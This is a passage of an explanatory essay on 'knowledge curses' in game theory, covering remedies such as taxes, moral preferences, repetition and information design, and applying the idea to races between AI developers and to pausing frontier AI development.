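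Even cheap information raises people's payoffs much less than it raises the success of groups. In the model, people who buy information follow simple rules, such as contributing only if the group needs at least four contributors, instead of working out whether their contribution is likely to decide the outcome. Even before subtracting the price of the information, they earn less than they would by always contributing or never contributing, whichever is better.

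The information helps more if buyers share it with their group, because one purchase then lets several people coordinate. Groups then start to cooperate at lower levels of risk, although some people leave the buying to others. At high enough risk, the buyers still earn more than these free-riders, who defect whenever nobody in their group has bought the information. If the information also passes through a social network, fewer people buy it and more groups succeed, but false reports from well-connected people can do great damage.

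The same paper summarises two experiments on whether real people buy such information. In a public-goods game studied by Van Driessche and colleagues, participants were willing in more than half of their decisions to pay to learn unknown odds. How much they would pay depended on their attitude to ambiguity, as Jamison and Karlan had suspected of their bidders. Xu and Stangenberg let people buy private information about the exact value of an uncertain threshold. Groups provided the public good more often when members could buy this information, and more often still when others could see who had bought it.

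### When ignorance supports cooperation and when it prevents it

Much of the difference between these results comes from what people do before they learn anything. If people already contribute because doing so benefits them personally on average, knowledge can only make them stop in some states of the world, whereas if they don't contribute, it can only make them start.

A mask has an average own effect of +1, but its own effect against the intermediate strain is −1. People who learn that they face this strain therefore stop wearing masks, even though others still need them to. In the chip game with a threshold between 100 and 200, an expensive chip has an average own effect of −€0.80. But the last chip needed to reach a known threshold has an own effect of +€14.05, so players who know the threshold have a strong reason to buy it. Learning the threshold therefore helps the players, unlike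 learning the strain, which hurts the mask wearers.

In the threshold experiments, therefore, players who didn't know the threshold already had no selfish reason to cooperate. Nor could players learn that the threshold was out of reach, because it never exceeded the 200 chips that the ten of them could buy between them. If it were instead equally likely to be 150 or 250, players who didn't know which could still sensibly buy 15 chips each, because if any of them bought fewer, the group would lose its even chance of avoiding the €15 loss. They would each gain €1.50 from the chips themselves and lose €15 half the time, for an average of −€6. Selfish players who knew the threshold would reach 150 but would buy nothing if it was 250, which they couldn't reach, and would average −€6.75. With these thresholds, the same game that shows the benefits of knowledge would produce a small knowledge curse.

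Real players might escape the dilemma. In the 2012 experiment, when the threshold was uncertain, players most often bought only the ten cheap chips. If they still bought those ten when they knew that the threshold was 250 and out of reach, each would gain €4 from them. Their average payoff over the two thresholds would then be −€4.75, which is better than if they didn't know the threshold.

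## What can undo the curse

Basu and Weibull close their article with a short list of remedies: rules and taxes, agreements made before a discovery, and a wish to do the right thing. They attach no figures to these remedies, but readers can work them out from the payoff tables for the moon game. The figures depend on how both players act in each phase.

| What both players do | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Average |
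|---|---|---|---|
| A in phase 1, B in phase 2 (informed and selfish) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Always B | 98 | 2 | 50 |
| Always A (uninformed) | 4 | 102 | 53 |
| B in phase 1, A in phase 2 | 98 | 102 | 100 |

No combination of actions gives the pair a higher total than the last row. A remedy can therefore restore the 53 that players had in ignorance or aim for 100, which requires someone to know the phase.

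### Rules and taxes

A law requiring everyone to always play A recovers the 53. It changes behaviour only in phase 2, where a player would gain 1 by switching to B, so a fine slightly above 1 is enough to enforce it. No other rule that is the same in every phase does better.

Reaching 100 requires a rule that changes with the phase. A penalty of more than 3 for choosing A in phase 1, and of more than 1 for choosing B in phase 2, makes the better action dominant in each phase. Agents never incur the penalties because they never choose the penalised actions.

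A flat tax on A can't undo the curse. Before tax, A is worth 3 more than B to the player who chooses it in phase 1, and 1 less in phase 2. A flat tax lowers A's value equally in both phases, so any tax high enough to stop players from choosing A in phase 1 also discourages it in phase 2, when they need it.

Economists since Arthur Pigou have proposed taxing an action by the amount of harm it does to others. In the moon game, the tax would be 97 for playing A in phase 1 and 101 for playing B in phase 2, which is far more than necessary but produces the right result. An authority that didn't know the phase could charge only for the average harm. Playing B instead of A lowers the other player's payoff by an average of 2, and a tax of 2 on B restores the payoff of 53.

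The players must see the tax before they choose. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) studies shoppers who see a price that includes a tax equal to each product's environmental cost. If the shoppers also know that the revenue comes back to them, being able to tell clean products from dirty ones doesn't change what they buy, because the price already reflects what the government knows about the products.

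### Agreements made before the discovery

Because the moon players are identical, each gains 97 from the phase-dependent rule, and they would accept it even after the discovery. The timing of an agreement matters more when players differ. In the variant where the first player's choice of A does little for the second, knowing the phase lowers the first player's payoff by 50 and raises the second's by 0.25, so the second player would vote against a ban on looking up the phase. If neither yet knew which player they would be, both would vote for the ban, because each would expect to lose about 25 from the knowledge.

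Basu and Weibull mention constitutions as agreements of this sort, which bind people far into an unknown future. It is difficult to write a rule for a game that nobody has seen. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, suggests that a constitution should exclude some actions, instead of prescribing one, before anyone knows what the game will be. He concedes that the idea is hard to formalise.

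One rule that needs no foresight requires everyone to keep acting, after any discovery, as they would have acted without it. This prevents every knowledge curse by definition, giving the moon players 53, the farmers 2 and the mask wearers 7. But it also blocks every benefit of new knowledge. At the mine, Ada and Ben would have to invest even after a report of poor ore, and would expect 4 instead of 7.

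People can also agree in advance on who will decide, without agreeing on the decision itself. Basu imagines soldiers who must suddenly all run up the same hill, out of ten, with no time to discuss which. If they have already named a commander, each soldier follows the order because he expects the others to follow it. An order alone would not work in the moon game, because a player in phase 2 gains 1 by ignoring it even if the other player obeys. The commander would need the power to punish, which can be abused. Basu also discusses tyrants who suppress revolts by exploiting what citizens know about one another, and concludes that people must write limits on their leaders before those leaders take office.

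### Moral motives

Basu and Weibull put most hope in morality, since it could make heavy taxes unnecessary. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, give it an exact form. Let π(*x*, *y*) be a player's payoff from action *x* when the other plays *y*. A person with degree of morality *κ*, between 0 and 1, maximises

(1 − *κ*) π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* π(*x*, *x*).

The second term is what the person would get if the other player did the same. At *κ* = 0 the person is selfish, and at *κ* = 1 they follow Kant's instruction to act only on a rule they would want everyone to adopt. They don't believe others will copy them.

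In phase 2, against someone who plays A, such a person values A at 102 and B at 103 − 101*κ*, so A is better if *κ* is above 1/101. The threshold is the same against someone who plays B. In phase 1, by the corresponding calculation, B is better if *κ* is above 3/97, or about 3 per cent.

These thresholds match the ones for sympathy, because A's effects in the moon game don't depend on what the other player does. In the stag hunt, the two motives can lead to different choices. If certain that the other hunter will chase hares, someone with *κ* above three quarters still goes for the stag, but a merely sympathetic hunter doesn't, because hunting the stag alone helps nobody.

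Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated *κ* from the choices of 136 people in 18 games. After excluding 24 people with extreme estimates, they report a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13. The median is more than three times what the moon game requires, so morality of this strength would prevent the catastrophic curse. But by the same calculation, people keep their masks on against the intermediate strain only if *κ* is above 1/7, or about 0.14, and the farmers keep spraying against the moth only if it is above one half, so the farmers' mild curse would remain.

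The same experiment gives a reason for caution even about the moon game, because participants also disliked earning less than the other player. When they were treated as a single typical person, they had a *κ* of 0.10 and lost 0.16 for every unit by which they fell behind and 0.24 for every unit by which they came out ahead. In phase 2, someone with these preferences plays A if they expect the other person to play A. But playing A against B leaves them 102 behind, so if they expect B they play B too. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which A is worth playing only if the other person is at least 18 per cent likely to play it. In phase 1, the threshold for B is 23 per cent. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted participants into two types, 38 per cent didn't mind being ahead, and for people of that type the thresholds would be about 50 and 63 per cent. All these thresholds extrapolate beyond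 the games used to estimate the preferences, in which exploiting a cooperator gained 5 to 45 points and the reward for cooperating was 45 to 75.

Suppose instead that a share *m* of the population is moral enough to cooperate whatever others do, and the rest are selfish. When a moral player meets a selfish one, the moral player gets 1 in both phases, while the selfish one averages 102. Across all meetings, moral players average 1 + 99*m* and selfish players 3 + 99*m*, so the population averages 3 + 97*m*. Just over half the population must be moral for this average to return to 53. Each additional moral person raises the average, but moral players always average 2 less than selfish ones, so people who copy the more successful will abandon morality.

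Alger and Weibull's main theorem supports the same conclusion. When evolution acts on preferences that others can't see, it favours a degree of morality equal to the population's degree of assortment. With random pairing, as in the basic moon game, both are zero.

In Basu and Weibull's Hawk–Dove example, only complete morality removes the curse. Players with morality *κ* fight with probability (1 − *κ*)/[*c*(1 + *κ*)] in a symmetric equilibrium, and each expects

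½(1 − *k*/*c*), where *k* = [(1 − *κ*)/(1 + *κ*)]².

This is still a concave function of the cost *c* for every *κ* below 1, so learning the cost still lowers the average payoff, by *k*/48. At *κ* = 0.10, about two thirds of the selfish players' loss remains. The loss disappears only at *κ* = 1, when nobody fights.

Information can also backfire among moral shoppers if there is no tax. Shoppers who know only the average environmental harm buy a little less of every product. Labels lead them to buy more of the cleaner products, and Fosgerau and Weibull prove that total purchases don't fall, assuming that production costs don't vary with the harm and that demand has a common convex shape. In their worked example, labels still reduce total environmental harm if no product's harm exceeds 2/*κ* times the average value people place on the product. When *κ* is 0.13, this limit is about 15 times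 the average value, so labels would usually help.

Taxes and morality can partly replace each other. With a *κ* of 0.02, moon players need no penalty in phase 2, and the phase 1 penalty can drop from 3 to about 1.1. Fosgerau and Weibull similarly find that when equally moral, well-informed shoppers don't know that the tax revenue comes back to them, the best tax is 1 − *κ* times the harm. If the shoppers do know, the best tax equals the full harm, because the revenue exactly compensates everyone for the damage and leaves no net harm for the shoppers to consider.

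### Meeting the same person again

Repeating the game can undo the curse even without morality. If the players know each round's new phase and give the next round a weight of at least 0.03, the threat of permanent defection sustains the full 100, as calculated earlier. At a weight of about 0.02, the same threat can still keep them playing A in phase 2, which restores the 53.

Players have to notice when someone breaks the arrangement. This is easy in a pair, because a player who plays A in phase 2 gets 102 if the other also played A and 1 if not. Even if players notice only one breach in a hundred, cooperation holds at a weight of 0.76 or more, which is plausible for neighbours or regular trading partners.

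The collapse from 53 to 3 is therefore inevitable only among people who hardly expect to meet again or who can't tell who harmed them. In a crowded station during an epidemic, for example, each passenger may infect many strangers, and nobody can trace an infection to a particular unmasked passenger.

But repetition doesn't guarantee the better result. Playing A in phase 1 and B in phase 2 forever remains an equilibrium, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem that the players may fail to solve. If the last round is known, backward induction rules out the better result entirely, as Basu points out for repeated dilemmas in general. Over ten rounds, selfish players who know the phase then get a total of 30, while players who never know it get 530 because A is dominant for them in every round.

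### Keeping players in the dark

If nobody can enforce a rule, a government that knows the phase might keep it secret or reveal only part of what it knows. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the theory of such choices, in which a designer decides what players learn but can't force them to do anything. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) explains that the designer can treat any disclosure scheme as a set of recommendations that players want to follow.

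In the moon game, that requirement means the designer can't do better than saying nothing. A player who follows a recommendation of B loses 3 in phase 1 and gains 1 in phase 2, so the player will obey only if the recommendation comes at least three times as often in phase 2 as in phase 1. If both players receive it, each recommendation of B in phase 1 raises their payoffs from 4 to 98, a gain of 94 per player. But it must be matched by at least three in phase 2, each of which lowers their payoffs from 102 to 2, for a total loss of at least 300 per player. The designer therefore does best never to recommend B, and both players then play A for an average payoff of 53. Sending the two players different recommendations doesn't help, because each player's action changes the payoffs by the same amount whatever the other player does.

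Players sometimes do better with partial information than with none or all of it. Suppose phase 2 occurs 80 per cent of the time. Uninformed players then choose B and average 21.2, while fully informed players average 2.4. If the designer recommends A to both players every time in phase 1 and three-quarters of the time in phase 2, they are just barely willing to follow the recommendation, and average 62.4. The mask wearers also did best with a test that gave them only partial information. *LQG Information Design* (2023) derives general conditions under which disclosing nothing is the best policy.

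Even where secrecy works, it gives up the extra 47 that a phase-dependent rule would yield, along with any other use of the knowledge. If knowing the phase also helped sailors predict tides, and this was worth more than 50 to each person per round, publishing would be better despite the curse. People are also still tempted by the private gain of ½ from finding out the phase, including the officials who guard the secret. If inspectors caught only one look-up in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed 50 to outweigh that gain.

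Hiding who moves first can work better than hiding the phase. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) describes an example by Nishihara in which two prisoners are asked, one after the other, to confess. Their lawyer promises to advise each to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and to reveal nothing else. A prisoner who hears "stay silent" doesn't know whether he is first or second. If he is first and confesses, the other will find out and confess too.

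The same arrangement would let informed moon players cooperate if they moved in turn. In phase 2, a player who hears that the other hasn't defected gets 102 by playing A. Playing B gives 103 if the player moves second but 2 if the player moves first, an average of 52.5. In phase 1, cooperating gives 98, and defecting also averages 52.5. Both players therefore cooperate and average 100, without needing fines, morals or later rounds. However, they need a trustworthy go-between who sees the first move, and they have to follow the reasoning, which most of Anwar and colleagues' participants failed to do in a similar game.

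### Who could have prevented it

Basu and Weibull end by rejecting the belief that "whatever happens because of human choice can be prevented". They argue that even if each member of a group is responsible for their own action, the group isn't necessarily responsible for the combination of those actions.

Basu illustrates this with a game he calls Greta's Dilemma, after the climate activist Greta Thunberg. One producer chooses between farming and making bricks, and a second chooses between coal and dairy. Each cell gives the first producer's income, then the second's, then what is left for a future generation.

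| | Second mines coal | Second makes dairy products |
|---|---|---|
| **First farms** | 100, 101; future 2 | 100, 100; future 8 |
| **First makes bricks** | 101, 100; future 0 | 101, 101; future 4 |

If both producers are selfish, the first makes bricks and the second goes into dairy, which leaves the future generation with an income of 4. If the first producer meets Thunberg and comes to value the future generation's income as much as their own, farming becomes their dominant strategy. The second, still selfish, expects this and switches to coal, so the first producer's concern for the future generation halves its income to 2.

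Making the second producer moral too would solve the problem. If the second producer gave the future generation a weight above one sixth, dairy would be its better choice and the future generation would get 8. But universal morality doesn't always help. In *The Samaritan's Curse*, Basu (2021) had already constructed a game in which a whole society becomes moral and the group behaves worse.

Greta's Dilemma also depends on the order of moves. If the first producer could build the brick kiln before the second chose, the second would go into dairy. The moral producer would prefer that outcome to farming beside a coal mine, by 105 to 102. Basu considers only a producer who pretends to be selfish, and replies that the second would foresee a last-minute switch to farming. That reply doesn't apply if the kiln has already been built.

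Basu accepts that someone could have prevented the worst outcomes. By choosing dairy, the second producer can guarantee the future generation at least 4, whatever the first producer does. Individual responsibility is even clearer in the moon game. The players can't protect themselves, but in phase 2 each can spare the other a loss of 101 by giving up 1, and declines to. If the players have a legislature that could impose a small fine, they could also have prevented the harm as a group. Basu and Weibull's claim is more convincing where no such body exists, as between governments or strangers.

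Robert Aumann treats collectives like individuals to explain how people assign moral blame for events such as the My Lai massacre, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Robert Aumann*.

Basu distinguishes whether people deserve blame from whether to blame them. People dislike being called immoral, so criticism can change what they do even if their critics don't hold them responsible. In the moon game, disapproval would have the same effect as a fine. If it lowered a player's payoff by more than 3 in phase 1 and more than 1 in phase 2, informed players would average 100.

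## Whether advanced AI could set off such a trap

In his 2026 column, Basu applies the knowledge curse to AI in a single sentence, writing that the rise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can perform any human cognitive task, "could prove to be one such event". He doesn't say who the players would be, what they would choose between, or which fact about the world they would learn.

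Most of the column is about other dangers. Machines that outperform people at almost everything could make paid work obsolete and leave billions without a livelihood. A few billionaires who controlled the machines could rule everyone else. Basu wants redistribution, international cooperation and a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold.

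### What would have to be true

AGI could cause a knowledge curse only if it gave people a new action, or knowledge of some state, that changed what they do. The change would have to harm others more than it benefited the person who made it. Laws, norms and the fear of retaliation would also have to develop too slowly to prevent the harm.

Building AGI is mainly a new action, like building the atomic bomb, rather than a new fact about the world. But AGI could also make discoveries, perhaps faster than legislators can respond to them. Suppose one discovery a year creates a dilemma, and legislators take five years to resolve each one. Then five dilemmas are unresolved at any time. If AI makes discoveries ten times as fast and legislators are no quicker, fifty are unresolved. Useful discoveries would also come ten times as fast, and AI might help draft and enforce the rules, so the overall effect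 could be good or bad.

Lost jobs are a knowledge curse only if the firms lose as well as the workers, and a firm that replaces its workers normally gains. Suppose two firms each pay their workers 4, and each firm's workers spend 2 at each firm. A machine that does the same work as one firm's workers costs 1. A firm that automates alone saves 3 and loses 2 in sales, for a gain of 1, while the other firm also loses 2 in sales. If both automate, each firm saves 3 but loses 4 in sales, so each is worse off by 1, and the workers have no income. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only because the goods that the workers would have bought go unsold. If the firms found other buyers, they would gain from automating.

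Concentrated power doesn't meet the definition either, because the few people who end up in control gain. Everyone loses only in expectation, before anyone knows who will win. The race between AI developers is closer to that case, since each developer hopes to win and a disaster could hurt them all.

### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity *e* is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1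 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams choose once, and their choices depend on what they know. In the table, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1, *x* for the winner's capability and *Δ* for its lead over the second team.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
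| Its own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)*k*], or *k*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] if *μ* ≥ *k* |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)], plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] if *μ* ≥ *e* |

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by half a point, but its AI becomes one point less likely to work in the half of cases where it wins. The two effects cancel, so both teams stay fully safe.

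If each team knows its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A weak team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win otherwise. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one third.

If both teams' capabilities are common knowledge, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. At that level the other team can't overtake it even by abandoning safety altogether. With a lead of 0.1, the leader therefore has only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

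Each team's expected payoff is half the chance that the winner's AI works. This payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when each team learns its own capability, and to 0.29 when each also learns the other's. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". It is an example of what Basu and Weibull named a knowledge curse eleven years later.

The race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, though, because no level of safety is a team's best choice regardless of what the others do. It is closer to the Berkeley auctions, in which bidders who knew each other's valuations bid away much of their profit. In the race, teams give up safety instead of money, and no seller gains what they give up.

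The formulas give different results for other races:

| Race | No knowledge | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Having five teams instead of two does more harm than any amount of knowledge. In the third row, capability matters much more than risk-taking, so teams that know only their own capability cause a disaster only if both are weak, while teams that know everything can cause one whenever their capabilities are close. In the last row, where the rivals are less hostile and risk-taking matters more, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

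Complete ignorance is at least as safe as the alternatives. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers who constantly test their own systems are no longer so ignorant, so they mainly have to decide whether to share what they learn with their rivals.

### When luck decides the race

The best score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter, *m*, measures how reliably the better score wins. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 per cent if *m* is 6.

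Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. Two equally capable states with maximum enmity would give up safety completely if luck played no part. When luck is included, the model's formula for the chance of winning implies that they stay fully safe if *m* is at most 2. Above that, they choose a safety level of 2/*m*, which is one third when *m* is 6 and one tenth when *m* is 20.

Disclosure therefore leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap and to cut corners if it reveals a narrow one. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above 6.

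The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The space race illustrates how openness can also do harm. The launch of Sputnik made Soviet progress public, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

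In *Information in Risky Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that disclosure is probably beneficial early on, when nobody yet knows which line of research will succeed. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### When rivals can see each other stop

In both of those models, each side makes a single decision. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms, each of which keeps developing its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits lasts until both have stopped. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

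If we take the unit of time in the main numerical example to be a year, a year of development raises a firm's profit by about 65 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 22 per cent. Firms discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. The hazard is 1, so a disaster comes after one year of racing on average.

To see what kind of game this is, suppose first that each firm must choose once between stopping now and never stopping. The table gives the first firm's expected payoff as a multiple of its current annual profit. It includes a lower hazard of 0.48, at which a disaster occurs after about two years on average.

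| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 0.48 | Either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first races | 1.7 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Only the first stops | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Both race | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

At a hazard of 1, the game is a stag hunt, because each firm wants to stop if the other does. At 0.48, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Below 0.25, both firms would earn more by racing together than by stopping together, so they would have no dilemma.

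These payoffs can produce the kind of curse Basu's column describes. While the hazard is unknown, the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm's best choice depends on the other's, and two firms that trust each other stop and get 10 each. If research then reveals the hazard, they still stop when it is 1, but when it is 0.48 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race and get only 3 each. Each firm's expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.5. Fudenberg and Koh don't make this calculation, but it follows from their payoff formulas.

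The curse can only affect firms that have already stopped out of caution. Firms that were racing before the research came out got a payoff of 2.1, and learning the hazard cannot leave them worse off. AI developers had not stopped in 2026, so evidence about the danger was more likely to prompt restraint than to end it.

In the full model, firms can react to each other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop right away at a hazard of 1, because a firm that stops first knows that its rival will follow. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, never stopping is also an equilibrium. Firms can tolerate such a long delay because stopping together is worth so much more than racing.

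Doubt about whether the rival is rational does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be irrational and never stop, and that news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. If the chance that a rival is rational is below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Above 17 per cent, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as the firms become more confident that their rival is rational.

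Faster news of what a rival is doing can keep firms from stopping a race. When the chance that a rival is rational is about 8 per cent, firms can agree to stop together if news takes longer than about two years and four months. If it takes between about seven months and two years and four months, each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, they can stop because one firm can go first without losing too much.

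### Pacing and hidden progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a joint pause. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by September. That month, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

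In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down without a government's help. The firms can now change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. A firm can race at full speed or pace, which means staying level with safety research.

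Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is lower than this, the firms prefer to race. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. (If the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant.)

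In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is ½, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advanced at 0.8 instead and the hazard were constant, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research and a higher hazard both favour pacing.

When firms chose only once between stopping and racing, a hazard between *α* − *β* and *α* produced a prisoner's dilemma. The range in which both equilibria exist differs from that one only by the factor 1 − *g*. Cooperation is possible there because a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to do the same. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation possible in the same way.

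Secrecy weakens this threat. If a firm's new models stay hidden for some time before release, the firm can race and build a lead before its rival notices. In the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing is an equilibrium only if this delay is at most 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9 the limit is 0.61, and at a hazard of 1 or more pacing is an equilibrium at any delay.

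The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. So when the hazard is low, racing can be the best joint plan for the firms but bad for everyone else a disaster would hurt.

### Why transparency can help or harm

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice, which is how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn how fast their rivals are going and can respond, so a firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival will notice. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what firms disclose and whether their rivals still have time to react.

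Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the organisation METR, follow progress inside a firm before it releases a model. A detailed report could contain evidence that speeds up other developers, so the firm might withhold it.

Neither model covers this danger, because disclosure in both reveals how far or how fast a rival has gone, but not how to catch up. Evidence that helped weaker developers catch up would narrow the leader's advantage, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller advantage takes more risk. But a firm that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason for withholding evidence. The evaluator could still publish an estimate of the firm's speed, the kind of information that helps sustain pacing.

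For information about danger to help, someone must also be able to act on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety tests achieve little if nobody can stop the development or release of a system that fails them.

### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played competing companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The winner got a prize of 100, which the two shared if they tied. A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a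 maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, which made unsafe choices somewhat more often than the others.

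The opponent's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high when the opponent had just made one. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, though this result depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. In the analysis they had originally planned, the estimated effect of the opponent's last choice is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. The results are therefore only weak evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals. They also don't test the knowledge curse, because everyone could see the opponent's progress and last choice.

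Nor is a single round of this race a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe development is dominant, but two unsafe players get 2 each in a round and two safe players get only 1 each. The danger comes from the setback at the end. The average payoffs over the whole race, for players who always make the same choice, are as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
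|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe play is dominant and leaves both players slightly better off, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between these two plans is a stag hunt. But a player can also choose unsafe play just once. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, that single choice wins the whole prize and has an expected payoff of about 103 at 60 per cent, or 99 at 90 per cent. Each player therefore has a strong reason to make it, so safe play is much harder to sustain than it appears from the table.

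### Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma

The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei are consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma among AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh take them to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would keep to the pause if it could resume in secret.

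Whether advanced AI could set off such a trap depends partly on how the danger arises. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from that of using an existing one. A pause removes only the first. If a model already in use has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a catastrophe, a year's pause still carries a risk of about 11 per cent. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that all danger ends when development stops, which makes stopping look especially attractive.

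If the danger persists after firms stop developing, the result can reverse. Fudenberg and Koh find that only a rising danger then discourages further development. Firms that face a high but steady danger have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

There may also be fewer racers than developers fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to build AI far beyond human intelligence. If that is right, a country that races because it expects China to race is making the same mistake the United States made about Soviet missiles, and accurate information about the rival would reduce the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a similar example from Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would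 fail to build one.

### AI systems as players

AI systems may become players when they trade, bid or negotiate on someone's behalf. In the Traveler's Dilemma and the Berkeley auctions, people often avoid the trap because they don't reason as strictly as game theory assumes. AI systems that did reason that strictly, and expected each other to do the same, would lose this protection. They would claim $2 in the Traveler's Dilemma and bid away most of their profit in the auctions.

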